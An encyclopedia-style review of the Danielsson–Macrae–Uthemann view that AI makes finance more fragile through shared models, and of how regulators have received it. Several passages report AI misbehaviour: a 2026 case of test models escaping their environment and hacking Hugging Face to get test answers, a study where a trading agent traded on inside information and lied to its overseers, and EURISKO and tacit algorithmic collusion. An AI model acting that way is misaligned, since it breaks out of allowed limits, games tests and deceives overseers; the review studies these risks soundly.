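# Reception and critique of the Danielsson–Macrae–Uthemann view of AI and financial stability

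## What Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann argue

Banks, investment funds and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to measure risk, manage cash and pick investments, and some of their supervisors use it too. Economists disagree about whether this makes financial crises more or less likely. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022) expect AI to manage everyday financial risk well, but they also expect the financial system as a whole to become more fragile, partly because AI does this well.

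Jon Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann first made the argument in *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk* (2017). Danielsson directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics. Macrae and Uthemann wrote the paper as members of the centre, and Uthemann also worked at the Bank of Canada. The *Journal of Banking and Finance* accepted the final text in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and this timing matters for one of the paper's premises.

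Smaller combinations of the three have written related work before and after the joint paper. Uthemann co-wrote a paper on AI in financial regulation and, with Danielsson, *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025), which models AI-driven crises. Macrae co-wrote a 2016 column on cyber risk with Danielsson and Morgane Fouché, and an October 2025 VoxEU column with Danielsson on the boom in AI investment, *Of AI bubbles and crashes*. Danielsson alone wrote the most recent restatement of their view, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of lecture slides for the textbook *Global Financial Systems*.

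### The concepts

Systemic risk is the risk that the whole financial system, rather than a single firm, stops working. Procyclicality is the tendency of financial behaviour to amplify booms and downturns. Banks lend freely in good times and cut back in bad ones, and regulation can make this worse. If the capital a bank must hold depends on recent loan defaults, the requirement is low in a boom, when few borrowers default, and high in a slump, when capital is hardest to raise.

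Endogenous risk is risk created by how market participants react to events and to one another. Danielsson and the economist Hyun Song Shin introduced the term in 2002, in contrast to exogenous risk, which comes from outside the system. The 2017 draft's example of exogenous risk is an asteroid strike. Endogenous risk can arise when prices fall and lenders ask investment funds for more collateral. The funds sell assets to raise it, which pushes prices down further.

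Two episodes show why the difference matters to Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann. On 19 October 1987 the American stock market fell by about 23%, a loss of some $600 billion, with almost no effect on the wider economy. The American subprime mortgage market before 2008 was worth less than $1.2 trillion. If half the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered half of what those borrowers owed, the loss would have been under $300 billion, and actual losses were much smaller. Yet the threat of those losses nearly brought down the financial system, because it exposed links between institutions that nobody had noticed.

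Danielsson and colleagues divide risk control into micro and macro problems. Micro problems concern the day-to-day risk of single firms, such as a large loss on one trading position, fraud, or a breach of the rules. Data are plentiful, most of the objectives are written in the rules, and mistakes show up quickly. Macro problems concern the rare, severe failure of the system or of large institutions, and the consequences of a decision may take decades to appear. Danielsson and colleagues define AI as an algorithm that makes decisions people would otherwise make. They argue that it suits micro problems but doubt that it suits macro ones, for three reasons.

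### The premises and what follows from them

1. Crises are rare, and each is different. A typical member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. An algorithm that learns from examples therefore has few examples, and the next crisis will probably start somewhere the last one did not. Much of the relevant information also sits in separate firms and agencies that rarely share it. In 2008 the danger from structured credit (loans bundled and resold as securities) was visible only in the aggregate market, which nobody could measure beforehand.

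2. Behaviour changes once someone tries to control it. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules depend on the policies they live under, so that patterns from one regime are a poor guide to the next. Charles Goodhart had made a related point in 1974: a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers lean on it. An algorithm trained on past reactions to policy cannot simply assume that people will react the same way to its own policies.

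3. Nobody can fully specify the objective for the whole system. "Keep the financial system safe" does not tell a machine how to trade one group's losses against another's. Human officials start from vague aims and revise them as a crisis unfolds. They also stay vague on purpose, because a bank that is certain of rescue will take more risk.

Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann derive three dangers from these premises, one of which they call optimisation against the system. Traders, criminals and hostile states look for gaps in the rules, and a supervisory AI with fixed objectives is easier to predict than a committee of officials. An attacker needs to find only one gap, while the supervisor has to watch everything and work out how people will respond when it closes a gap. Engineers in other fields protect such systems by making their responses partly random, but a regulator that did so would face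 awkward legal questions. The damage can also happen without bad intent. The authors cite experiments by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude.

Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann next warn about trust in AI. AI will probably perform very well for years, because in calm periods it is constantly tested on the things it does well. Officials will then give it larger decisions. But a long record in calm markets is very little guide to how AI will perform in a crisis, and by then the staff may no longer understand the system well enough to take over. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann give the cautionary example of EURISKO, a 1980s program that beat human opponents in a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships, which no one had thought to forbid.

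Both dangers are most serious when an authority puts AI in charge of macro decisions. Danielsson and colleagues recommend heavy scrutiny of any such use, and rejection where these problems arise. Greater procyclicality is different because an authority could follow all of their advice about its own systems and still face it. In the 2017 draft, they expected AI to raise systemic risk even if firms and supervisors used it only for micro problems.

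### How better risk models lead to simultaneous selling

The mechanism is risk monoculture, in which most institutions measure and manage risk with the same few models, data and methods. Most financial institutions want roughly the same thing, the highest expected profit within a limit on risk. With crude risk models, each institution misses its best portfolio in a different way. Better measurement brings each one closer to its best portfolio but, if they all work from similar data, also makes their portfolios more alike.

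Suppose two banks use the same model to estimate risk and return, and one accepts three times as much risk as the other. In the standard portfolio problem, both hold the same mix of risky assets, but the bolder bank holds three times as much of it. If the model then doubles its estimate of how much prices move, and nothing else changes, both banks have to sell half of each holding to stay within their risk limits. The shared model leads them to trade in the same way, which is why Danielsson and colleagues expect AI to unify behaviour even where risk appetites differ.

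In good years, better models produce fewer unpleasant surprises, so institutions grow more confident and take on more risk. Then something happens that the shared data did not contain. The institutions' models are all wrong in the same way, so they all revise their estimates in the same direction and sell at once. Few buyers remain, because the natural buyers run the same models, and prices fall much further than the news alone would justify.

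This differs from herding, in which investors follow what they see others do instead of their own information. Here, each bank could work in complete isolation and still sell on the same morning, because firms that share a model or data can make the same mistakes together. Experiments on AI investors try to separate these correlated errors from herding. The distinction matters in practice because hiding firms' trades from one another might reduce herding but would leave the common model unchanged.

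The weakest part of the argument is the claim that better models converge. In the 2017 draft, Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann write that a given dataset usually suggests only one optimal solution. That seems too strong. Two models can fit the past equally well and disagree about an event absent from the data, and a pension fund with liabilities forty years out should not hold the same portfolio as a trading desk. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann accept that differences in beliefs and objectives stabilise the system. But they argue that regulation, industry best practice and widely used platforms, such as BlackRock's Aladdin and MSCI's RiskMetrics, have been reducing those differences for decades, and that AI will speed this up. They do not measure how similar institutions' models already are, or how much AI adds to that similarity.

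### The quant funds of August 2007

Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann give one historical example in the paper. They write that in the summer of 2007, "AI-based" quantitative funds unexpectedly sold together, and feedback between their algorithms drove prices down. They cite the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo for this, but Khandani and Lo's own account differs in some important ways.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, studied funds that buy some shares and bet against others in roughly equal amounts, so that movements of the whole market should barely affect them. In the week of 6 August, several of the most successful funds lost heavily, and the following week the press reported losses of between 5% and 30% for the month so far. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' books, so they simulated a simple strategy of buying the shares that did worse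 than average the day before and betting against those that did better. With eight dollars of positions for every dollar of capital, the strategy lost 4.64% on Tuesday, 11.33% on Wednesday and 11.43% on Thursday, then gained 23.67% on Friday.

Khandani and Lo rely mainly on the rebound as evidence, because prices would not have recovered so quickly if the strategies had stopped working. They infer that the managers of one or more large portfolios had to sell in a hurry, probably because of losses on mortgage credit elsewhere in the same firm. Those sales pushed down the prices of whatever the portfolios held. Funds with similar holdings lost money, and their managers ended up selling at the same time without intending to, some by choosing to cut positions and some because they had breached limits set by their lenders.

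Khandani and Lo's evidence on why the funds held similar positions fits the 2022 argument very well. They point to managers who mined the same historical data for the same anomalies and used the same commercial risk models, including those of MSCI/BARRA. They also cast doubt on the objection that firms will abandon a crowded trade as it becomes less profitable. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007 as money flowed in, and funds typically responded to falling returns by borrowing more. Matching the 1998 return would have taken leverage of almost nine to one by 2007, compared with two to one in 1998.

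The trigger of the August 2007 episode fits the 2022 account less well. In that account, a surprise reaches every model at once and they all revise in the same way, whereas in Khandani and Lo's main account, one seller has a private problem and the damage spreads through overlapping holdings. Their later study, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, which the 2022 paper cites, comes a little closer. In it, they traced the first sales back to July and found signs that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell had pulled back from 8 August. They also allowed that several managers may have separately decided to reduce borrowing without knowing how many others held the same positions. They call all of these inferences indirect and speculative.

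The 2022 paper defines AI broadly enough to include funds' automated trading programs, but its definition also covers the simulated strategy, which is a single line of arithmetic with no learning in it. The funds kept their real methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how sophisticated they were. The simulation does show that a strategy could suffer that week's losses without machine learning. In Khandani and Lo's account, managers and lenders made the decisions to cut risk. Khandani and Lo also use a thought experiment to show that even a simple shared strategy can cause such losses. If enough funds bought shares with odd identification numbers and bet against those with even ones, a forced sale by one of them would hurt all the rest.

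August 2007 is decent evidence that shared methods produce shared losses, but poor evidence that AI makes this worse, since older tools were enough to produce such losses. It also fell short of a systemic event. Some funds collapsed, but the worst of the selling lasted days, and Khandani and Lo suggest that new investors may have stepped in to buy at the low prices. That would support Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann's view that variety among investors is stabilising. Danielsson seems to have dropped the original AI label, since the 2026 chapter describes the episode as funds "running the same strategies" and does not call them AI.

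### Do language models undo the premise about objectives?

In their 2022 paper, Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann have in mind a machine that scores the available actions against an explicit objective. They wrote that regulators would have to set out the AI's objectives in detail, that abstract goals were very unlikely to work, and that people were far from being able to ask a financial AI to explain a decision. Read literally, these claims are out of date, because anyone can now give a language model a loose instruction, ask why it chose as it did, and get a fluent reply.

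An AI can accept a vague goal, however, without interpreting it as its author would wish. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in their paper on AI in financial regulation (revised June 2024), had already shifted the argument in this direction, from treating vague goals as close to impossible in the 2022 version to treating them as possible and dangerous. They think AI is especially likely to rank its objectives badly when its operators give it abstract, high-level goals and it then meets circumstances absent from its training data, a description that closely fits a financial crisis.

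A case from July 2026 supports the revision. Danielsson reports that during a test of hacking ability run by OpenAI, two models escaped their closed environment, crossed the internet and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. EURISKO had done something similar, but it was far less capable and did no real damage. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, so the case is weak evidence of how often a deployed system would behave this way. It does show that leaving limits unstated is still unsafe, even with models that are fluent in ordinary language.

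The question about AI explanations is now whether they are true. Danielsson cites a controlled study by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn (2024), who told an AI trading agent to obey securities law and maximise profit. It traded on inside information and then lied to its overseers. A bank cannot estimate how often today's systems give false reasons from one staged scenario with a model now well behind the frontier. But the study does show that a plausible explanation is not proof, and a supervisor would most need the explanation when the AI had something to conceal.

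Perfectly reliable explanations would ease the problem of trust considerably but do much less about monoculture. If ten banks use the same model and it gives each of them the same accurate explanation for selling, all ten still sell. Danielsson and Uthemann make this point themselves. They want AI that can explain its conclusions, but they say this will not be sufficient and recommend that authorities also run alternative systems from several vendors, trained on different data. Language models also leave two other problems unsolved: crises are rare, and behaviour changes when someone tries to control it. The objection therefore weakens the 2022 paper's account of what AI is like, but doesn't affect most of its case about systemic risk.

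### The four vulnerabilities of 2026

Danielsson's August 2026 chapter reorganizes the argument around four weaknesses in the financial system that AI makes worse, and relies much less on what machines cannot do. The one remaining limitation is what Danielsson calls wrong-way risk. Trust in AI grows as it performs well in normal times, but it is least reliable in extreme events, when nobody knows how firms and authorities will react.

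Cyber attacks come first, and had no comparable place in the 2022 paper. AI makes them cheaper and more powerful, though firms contain most of them. The chapter's main concern is the double coincidence, Danielsson and Macrae's idea that a shock becomes systemic when it hits a system already under stress. A failed payment that looks like a computer fault on a quiet day would have looked like a bank running out of money on 1 October 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. A patient attacker can wait for such a day, or help create one by spreading a false report that a bank is failing. An authority therefore learns little about the worst case from the attacks it has already absorbed.

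The monoculture argument remains, with the important addition that the monoculture now includes the supervisor. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and most authorities cannot match them in-house. Downloadable models offer some independence, but their developers train them on much the same data. Danielsson names the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model, as the exception among the authorities. A supervisor is supposed to notice what no single firm can. If it uses the same model as the firms, it has the same blind spot and may mistake everyone's agreement for confirmation.

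The third weakness is that firms are outpacing their supervisors. Competition pushes firms to adopt AI, while supervisors still rely heavily on written reports, inspections and conversations. In 2022 Danielsson argued that AI would be safe and useful in everyday supervision because the micro rulebook is clear and stable. In 2026 he argues that these same qualities make the rulebook an unusually good target for firms' own AI, which could find ways to borrow that do not show up as borrowing, or get a portfolio through a stress test without reducing its risk. All of this may be legal. If firms use similar AI, they may also build up similar hidden exposures, which would turn a micro problem into a macro one.

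Finally, Danielsson expects AI to speed up crises. He thinks it could compress one from days or weeks into minutes or hours, faster than officials can respond. Bank treasuries, which manage banks' cash, are already among the largest users of AI in banking. In a run, parties rush to sell or withdraw funds because they expect others to do the same, and the first to leave lose least. When the investment firm Archegos failed, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. AI could also calm a panic by holding on or buying when a shock looks survivable, and Danielsson's 2025 model with Uthemann allows for either outcome.

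## How central banks and international bodies have received the argument

Central banks and international bodies now take the monoculture argument seriously, but it is unclear how much Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann influenced them. Some officials cite the 2022 paper, usually for one narrow point, while others reached a similar view independently or through other authors. These institutions have so far responded mainly with surveys and simulations, and they still know little about which models firms use.

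### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and standard-setting bodies, but its decisions are not binding. It published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* in November 2017, the same month as the first draft of Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann's paper. The FSB suggested that if one part of the financial sector used the same models and data, a shock could hit that whole part as if it were a single institution. This is very close to Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann's idea of risk monoculture. Given the timing, neither group is likely to have taken the idea from the other. Their agreement adds little evidence, though, because both were reasoning about what might happen.

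The FSB returned to the subject seven years later in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Financial Stability Board, 2024), which identified four weaknesses that AI could make worse: dependence on a few outside suppliers, market correlations (firms' trades, loans and prices moving together), cyber attacks, and poor models, data and governance.

The FSB gives four reasons why firms might use the same models and data. They may copy one another's choices. A supplier's model may improve as more customers use it, which attracts still more customers. Only a few models or datasets may be good enough to use. And firms may unknowingly use models trained on the same data, because suppliers do not always disclose their training data.

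These reasons are more convincing than the 2017 draft's claim that a dataset usually suggests only one optimal solution, because two banks could disagree about the best model and still buy from the same supplier. The FSB calls the first reason herding, but here firms copy each other's choice of model rather than each other's trades, so their errors are correlated.

From there, the FSB reasons much as Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann do. If AI systems at many firms read price signals in the same way, their trades can make prices swing further, leave too few buyers in a downturn, and raise the chance of a flash crash, in which prices collapse within minutes. Shared models could cause similar problems in lending and insurance pricing. The FSB adds that in an extreme market, the people in charge at many firms might switch off their automated systems at the same moment, and the sudden withdrawal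 could make things worse.

The FSB relies mostly on other authors for this argument. In the section on market correlations, it cites Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey's *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) three times, including for the central claim that models trained on similar data tend to make similar predictions. Gensler later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The section cites Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann's 2022 paper once, together with a 2023 note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for the point that models built to similar risk-management standards can make firms assess risk alike and so increase procyclicality. Elsewhere the FSB cites Danielsson and Uthemann's paper on AI and financial crises, but only on the growing concentration of the market for financial data.

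The FSB therefore endorses one step in the 2022 argument, on common standards, but does not cite the paper for the wider claim that AI handles micro problems well and macro problems badly.

Language models make the FSB's case somewhat stronger. Most financial firms cannot afford to train their own, so they start from a model that a technology company has trained. Most of these models have the same basic design, and developers train many of them partly on the same collections of web pages. A firm can add its own data afterwards, but the underlying model stays the same. The FSB also expects the overlap to grow if developers train future models on text generated by earlier models.

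The FSB expects hardly any effect on market correlations if firms use language models mainly to draft documents, train staff and look things up. This seems right, and it means the size of the risk depends on what firms do with AI rather than on how many of them have it. The FSB also thinks AI could lower correlations if it helps advisers build properly customised strategies or helps new kinds of investor enter the market.

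The second qualification is less reassuring than it looks. An adviser could use one model to build a thousand different portfolios, each suited to its owner's age, income and tastes. In ordinary times those portfolios would move less closely together. But if the model misjudges the risk of an asset, the mistake affects every portfolio, and the adviser may tell all the clients to sell that asset in the same week. Customisation does much less to reduce correlation when a shared estimate of risk drives trades than when clients' individual needs do.

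The FSB has little data to settle any of this. It reports that national authorities have only irregular snapshots of AI use, mostly from narrow groups of institutions, and know even less about firms outside the main regulations. Its advice in 2024 was therefore modest, suggesting that authorities fill the gaps in the data, check whether existing rules are adequate, and improve their own skills. In October 2025 it followed up with a report on how authorities could monitor AI adoption.

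### The Bank of England's 2025 assessment and the evidence from trading firms

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. A footnote in its April 2025 assessment, *Financial Stability in Focus* (Bank of England, 2025), cites Gensler and Bailey's paper and the one by Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann as examples of public discussion about AI's benefits and risks. The Bank does not base any particular claim on either paper.

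The committee's concerns are nevertheless much closer to the 2022 paper than the footnote suggests. It worries that traders will take increasingly correlated positions because they use a few common models and datasets or because firms converge on very similar designs. It warns that AI may perform badly in unprecedented shocks. It also cites a 2024 speech by one of its members, Jonathan Hall, who thought that a market of autonomous AI traders might absorb information better than a human one but be less resilient to shocks. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann describe nearly the same paradox.

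The committee imagines many lenders relying on the same open-source component or data library. An undetected error in it could lead all of them to misjudge the same risks and lend too cheaply to the same borrowers. Several large firms would then take losses at the same time and might all cut back on credit. The committee compares this with the collective mispricing of risk before 2008, which also shows that people can make such a mistake together without AI.

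The Bank also warns of a danger that does not depend on shared mistakes. An autonomous trading model might learn that it makes more money when markets are in trouble, and then act to make trouble more likely. Models might also learn to collude without their managers knowing. But the committee notes that AI could help firms manage risk better, so that fewer of them have to sell quickly when prices fall. It does not estimate which effect is larger.

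The most useful evidence in the assessment comes from the Bank's conversations with hedge funds and with principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. These firms mostly build their models in-house. Their experiments so far suggest that no single technique generally beats the others, or even older strategies, across the tasks they have tried. They mostly run the more complex models as rules-based systems with a person involved. They are experimenting with autonomous strategies, but the Bank found no sign of widespread use.

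This counts against the idea that AI had already made trading firms' models converge, because firms have less reason to choose the same technique when none is clearly best. The evidence is limited because it comes from market contacts and covers some of the most specialised firms. Banks and fund managers with smaller technical teams are more likely to buy models from a supplier. In-house models can also learn from the same price history, as the quant funds' models did in 2007. Still, the finding is better evidence on this point than anything in the 2022 paper, and it suggests that the danger of shared models may be greater outside specialist trading firms.

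### The IMF, the BIS and other bodies

According to the Bank of England, IMF staff preparing the October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* asked market participants and others what could go wrong if capital markets adopted generative AI more widely, and the top concerns were herding and market concentration. The IMF also found that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI. The answers show that people close to the market share the worry, but not that they are right. The patents show investment in AI, but firms patent techniques partly to stop competitors from using them, so the patents could as easily mean that firms are using different techniques as similar ones.

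Economists connected with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, put more weight on how quickly and widely firms can use generative AI. The Financial Stability Board draws on *Intelligent financial system* (2024), by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, when it warns that generative AI is more automatic, faster and more widespread than earlier kinds of AI and could therefore amplify several weaknesses at once. A December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, by Stephen Cecchetti and colleagues, lists model uniformity among the features of AI that could add to systemic risk.

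The European Central Bank (ECB) had made a similar point in an earlier article in its stability review. Finance Magnates, in *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance*, quotes the ECB's warning that supply and demand for financial assets could become systematically distorted if many institutions used AI to choose investments and relied on only a few suppliers. The warning applies only when both conditions hold, so it does not cover heavy use of many different systems, or a single dominant supplier whose product firms use only for paperwork.

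By the end of 2025, officials agreed on the basic idea as an account of what could happen. They had reached this view largely by reasoning from the same few facts about suppliers and training data.

### AI agents that react alike

In 2026 officials turned their attention from models that inform traders to AI agents, which can place trades or move money themselves. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a speech about them in June. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (The Business Times, 2026) reports her concern that agents could amplify volatility in a stressed market if they all responded the same way to similar prompts.

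In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England (2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents, and that common technologies and suppliers are linking financial firms more closely. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's committee thinks agents at different institutions might respond to similar information, or to one another, and move deposits and investments so quickly that firms and regulators have less time to react. It thinks this could happen even if every agent does what its owner intended.

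That last point is central to the 2022 argument. The report goes further than the 2022 paper by adding that agents that react to one another could cause trouble even if their owners had bought them from different suppliers. But similar reactions are not always a problem. If a company announces that it has lost half its money, every good agent should sell the company's shares. The danger is that agents will sell far more than the news justifies, and a regulator who sees only that everyone sold cannot tell whether this has happened.

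The committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited so far. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 80% of the firms that answered in full said they used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, Business Quarter reports. The share fell as the agents' freedom increased:

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
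|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The low figure of 2% is some comfort, but the mechanism does not require broad autonomy. An agent allowed only to cut a position when its risk estimate passes a limit would count as restricted, and it could still sell at the same time as hundreds of others. The 46% is therefore at least as relevant as the 2%. The figures also omit how many of the firms use agents built on the same model, which matters most for monoculture.

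The Bank of England is studying how AI agents behave together. In April 2026 it told Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused it of waiting to see what happened, that it was running scenario analysis and simulations. Insurance Journal reported in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) that these include tests for herding. With the BIS Innovation Hub, the Bank also runs Project Logos, in which AI agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. In October, Claims Journal reported in *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) that the Bank might go on to run a stress test.

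The Bank, the BIS and Germany's Bundesbank are also studying what officials could do if agents herd. *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (Now Finance, 2026) lists circuit breakers and kill switches among the options, to restrict or halt trading across a whole market when AI models malfunction. A market-wide halt would at least avoid the problem the FSB raised, where firms pull out separately and leave the remaining traders with nobody to sell to, but it would not change what the agents try to do when trading resumes.

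The FSB's work has so far dealt more with the conduct of individual firms. It has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. The areas Business Quarter names are management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. A firm could do well in all of them while using the same model as its competitors. In the 2022 paper's terms, these practices deal with micro problems. Officials have accepted the macro argument in their analysis, but most of what they have asked firms to do would have made sense without it.

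### Where correlated trading ranks among the risks

Officials rarely mention correlated trading first when they discuss AI risks. Both the FSB in 2024 and the Bank of England in April 2025 listed it among four main concerns. Since then, cyber attacks and the finances of AI companies have received more attention. When the Bank of England summarised the risks from the most advanced AI in July 2026, it began with cyber security and operational resilience (firms' ability to keep services running). Taaffe-Maguire (2026), in *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*, reports that the Bank's summary also warned of a possible stock market bubble and the opaque debts of AI companies.

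Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, put cyber risk first in an August 2026 letter to the G20 and also drew attention to AI-driven valuations. TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* reported at the start of September that he was concerned about AI's growing ability to exploit vulnerabilities, and about concentrated and intertwined investments that could lead to a market correction.

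Similar concerns have been raised in the United States. The Federal Reserve asks market contacts about threats to the financial system, and in its November 2026 report 87% of them named AI. *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that they pointed to cyber attacks, complicated AI financing, and the chance that disappointing AI profits would bring down share prices. In a speech a few days later, Fed governor Michael Barr added the risk of herd-like trading. He was concerned about traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, according to *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026).

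The people the IMF consulted in 2024 ranked herding first, but the Federal Reserve later asked a different question, so comparing the answers does not establish that opinion has changed. The IMF asked about generative AI in capital markets, where herding is an obvious risk, while the Federal Reserve asked about risks to the whole system. Circumstances had also changed by late 2026. AI companies were borrowing on a huge scale and AI had become far better at hacking, but nobody had yet seen a market crash that shared AI models clearly caused.

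### Triggers, the double coincidence and the AI boom

Danielsson objects to this approach, arguing that a list of triggers is not an analysis of systemic risk. Under his and Macrae's double coincidence, the state of the system matters as much as the shock. Knowing the shock, such as a cyber attack or a fall in AI shares, is not enough for officials to predict the damage, because that also depends on how much firms have borrowed, how they are connected, and whether they will all try to sell the same assets.

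On this view, cyber attacks and correlated trading should be considered together, because an attack might start a crisis and shared models might then determine how far prices fall. An authority that ranked cyber risk first and correlated trading fourth, and divided its efforts accordingly, could prevent many attacks and still be unprepared for one that succeeded on a bad day for markets.

The objection applies better to the headlines than to the analysis behind them. The FSB defines a vulnerability as a property of the financial system that can lead to disruption when a shock acts on it, so it already distinguishes vulnerabilities from shocks. The Bank of England does the same, and it also distinguishes weaknesses in single firms from weaknesses in the system. Officials therefore have the right framework, even if a short letter or press notice tends to reduce it to a list. The double coincidence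 is also difficult to apply. Almost any shock could be systemic if the system is weak enough, so the idea helps an official only if someone can measure that weakness beforehand.

The boom in AI investment is a good case for applying the double coincidence, and Danielsson and Macrae asked in their October 2025 column when an AI bust would become systemic. A large fall in share prices is not enough by itself. In the 2022 paper's comparison of 1987 and 2008, hidden links between institutions mattered more than the size of the losses. For AI, it is therefore more important to examine who has lent to the AI companies, and what else those lenders are exposed to, than whether the shares are overpriced.

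The official evidence on those links became more worrying during 2026. In November, the Bank of England estimated that the largest technology companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year. Morningstar, in *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), puts this at more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank of England describes the financing as increasingly complex, circular and opaque. It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products, so sales look healthy although little outside money has come in.

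The ECB (2026), in its *Financial Stability Review*, worries that the same loop makes the real demand for AI hard to judge. It thinks that the share prices of AI-related companies depend on very ambitious profit expectations. It warns that a fall in those prices could cause losses for banks through their strong links with investment funds and other non-banks, though it does not see banks as heavily exposed directly. A bank's own risk model may miss this kind of connection, because the loan is to a fund, while the danger is in what the fund owns.

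The second half of the double coincidence, a system already under strain, is also partly in place. In November 2026 the Bank of England found that higher interest rates and costs were weakening some households' finances, that government debts were harder to sustain, and that hedge funds had borrowed heavily by past standards, many of them for similar trades in government bonds. It concluded that several vulnerabilities were now more likely to materialise together. This is very close to Danielsson and Macrae's idea, though in the Bank's own terms. But the Bank also judged that the British financial system had been resilient and that little of the year's turbulence had spread from one market to another, so the strain was not yet close to that of October 2008.

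## Do AI investors herd or share the same errors?

Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann's monoculture argument is about correlated errors, but the best-known experiment on AI investors tests for herding. AI could therefore show no herding in that experiment and still cause the crisis they describe.

An experiment outside finance illustrates the difference between herding and sharing the same errors. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents arranging freight started with the same beliefs and did not watch one another. Their fad was complete before the market opened, whereas a fad that spreads by copying takes time to build up.

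A market price roughly reflects what investors believe on average, so the size of their average error shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose n firms each forecast an asset's value, each firm's error has a standard deviation (its typical size) of 1, and the correlation between any two firms' errors is ρ. The standard deviation of their average error is then √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 20 firms | 100 firms | Unlimited firms |
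|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If the firms' errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and adding firms makes the average more accurate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred firms is only about as accurate as that of two firms with independent errors. No firm in this example knows what the others are doing, so none of them is herding.

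### The Federal Reserve's trading game

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether AI agents herd. They reran a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, replacing the original 32 finance professionals in London with language models.

A computer sets an asset's value at either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Eight traders can each receive a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. In each round, every trader states what they would do if they saw white and if they saw blue. The computer then picks one trader, draws that trader's signal and carries out the matching trade. The others see the trade but not the signal, and an automated market maker adjusts the price. After eight rounds, everyone has had one turn.

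Asking traders what they would do on each colour of signal reveals herding. A trader who would buy on white and sell on blue is following the signal. A trader who would buy on either colour is in an information cascade, where private information no longer affects the choice. Hansen and Lee count a cascade as herding if the trader goes along with most of the earlier trades, and as contrarian if the trader goes against them.

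In one version of the game, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so herding is never profitable. After a single purchase, for example, the price rises from 50 to 70. A trader who then sees white should value the asset at about 84, and one who sees blue at 50, so each does best by following the signal. In the other version, the market maker assumes there is only a 15% chance that any news has arrived, so it adjusts the price slowly, but the traders know there is news. After several purchases the price is still too low, and buying can be profitable even on a bad signal.

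Hansen and Lee used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all now well behind the frontier. The table compares the models' average choices with those of the London professionals.

| Trader's choice | People, price adjusts fully | AI, price adjusts fully | People, price adjusts slowly | AI, price adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the signal on both colours | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
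| Follows it on one colour, does not trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Makes the same trade on either colour | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Does not trade on either colour | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trades against the signal on both colours | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

In Hansen and Lee's summary, AI followed its signal 61–97% of the time, against 46–51% for people. They put cascades at 0–9% of AI decisions and around 20% of human ones. The 20% figure fits only the version with full price adjustment. In the other version, people made the same trade whichever colour the signal was in 12% of decisions. If refusing to trade on either colour also counts as a cascade, the human figures in the two versions are about 31% and 29%.

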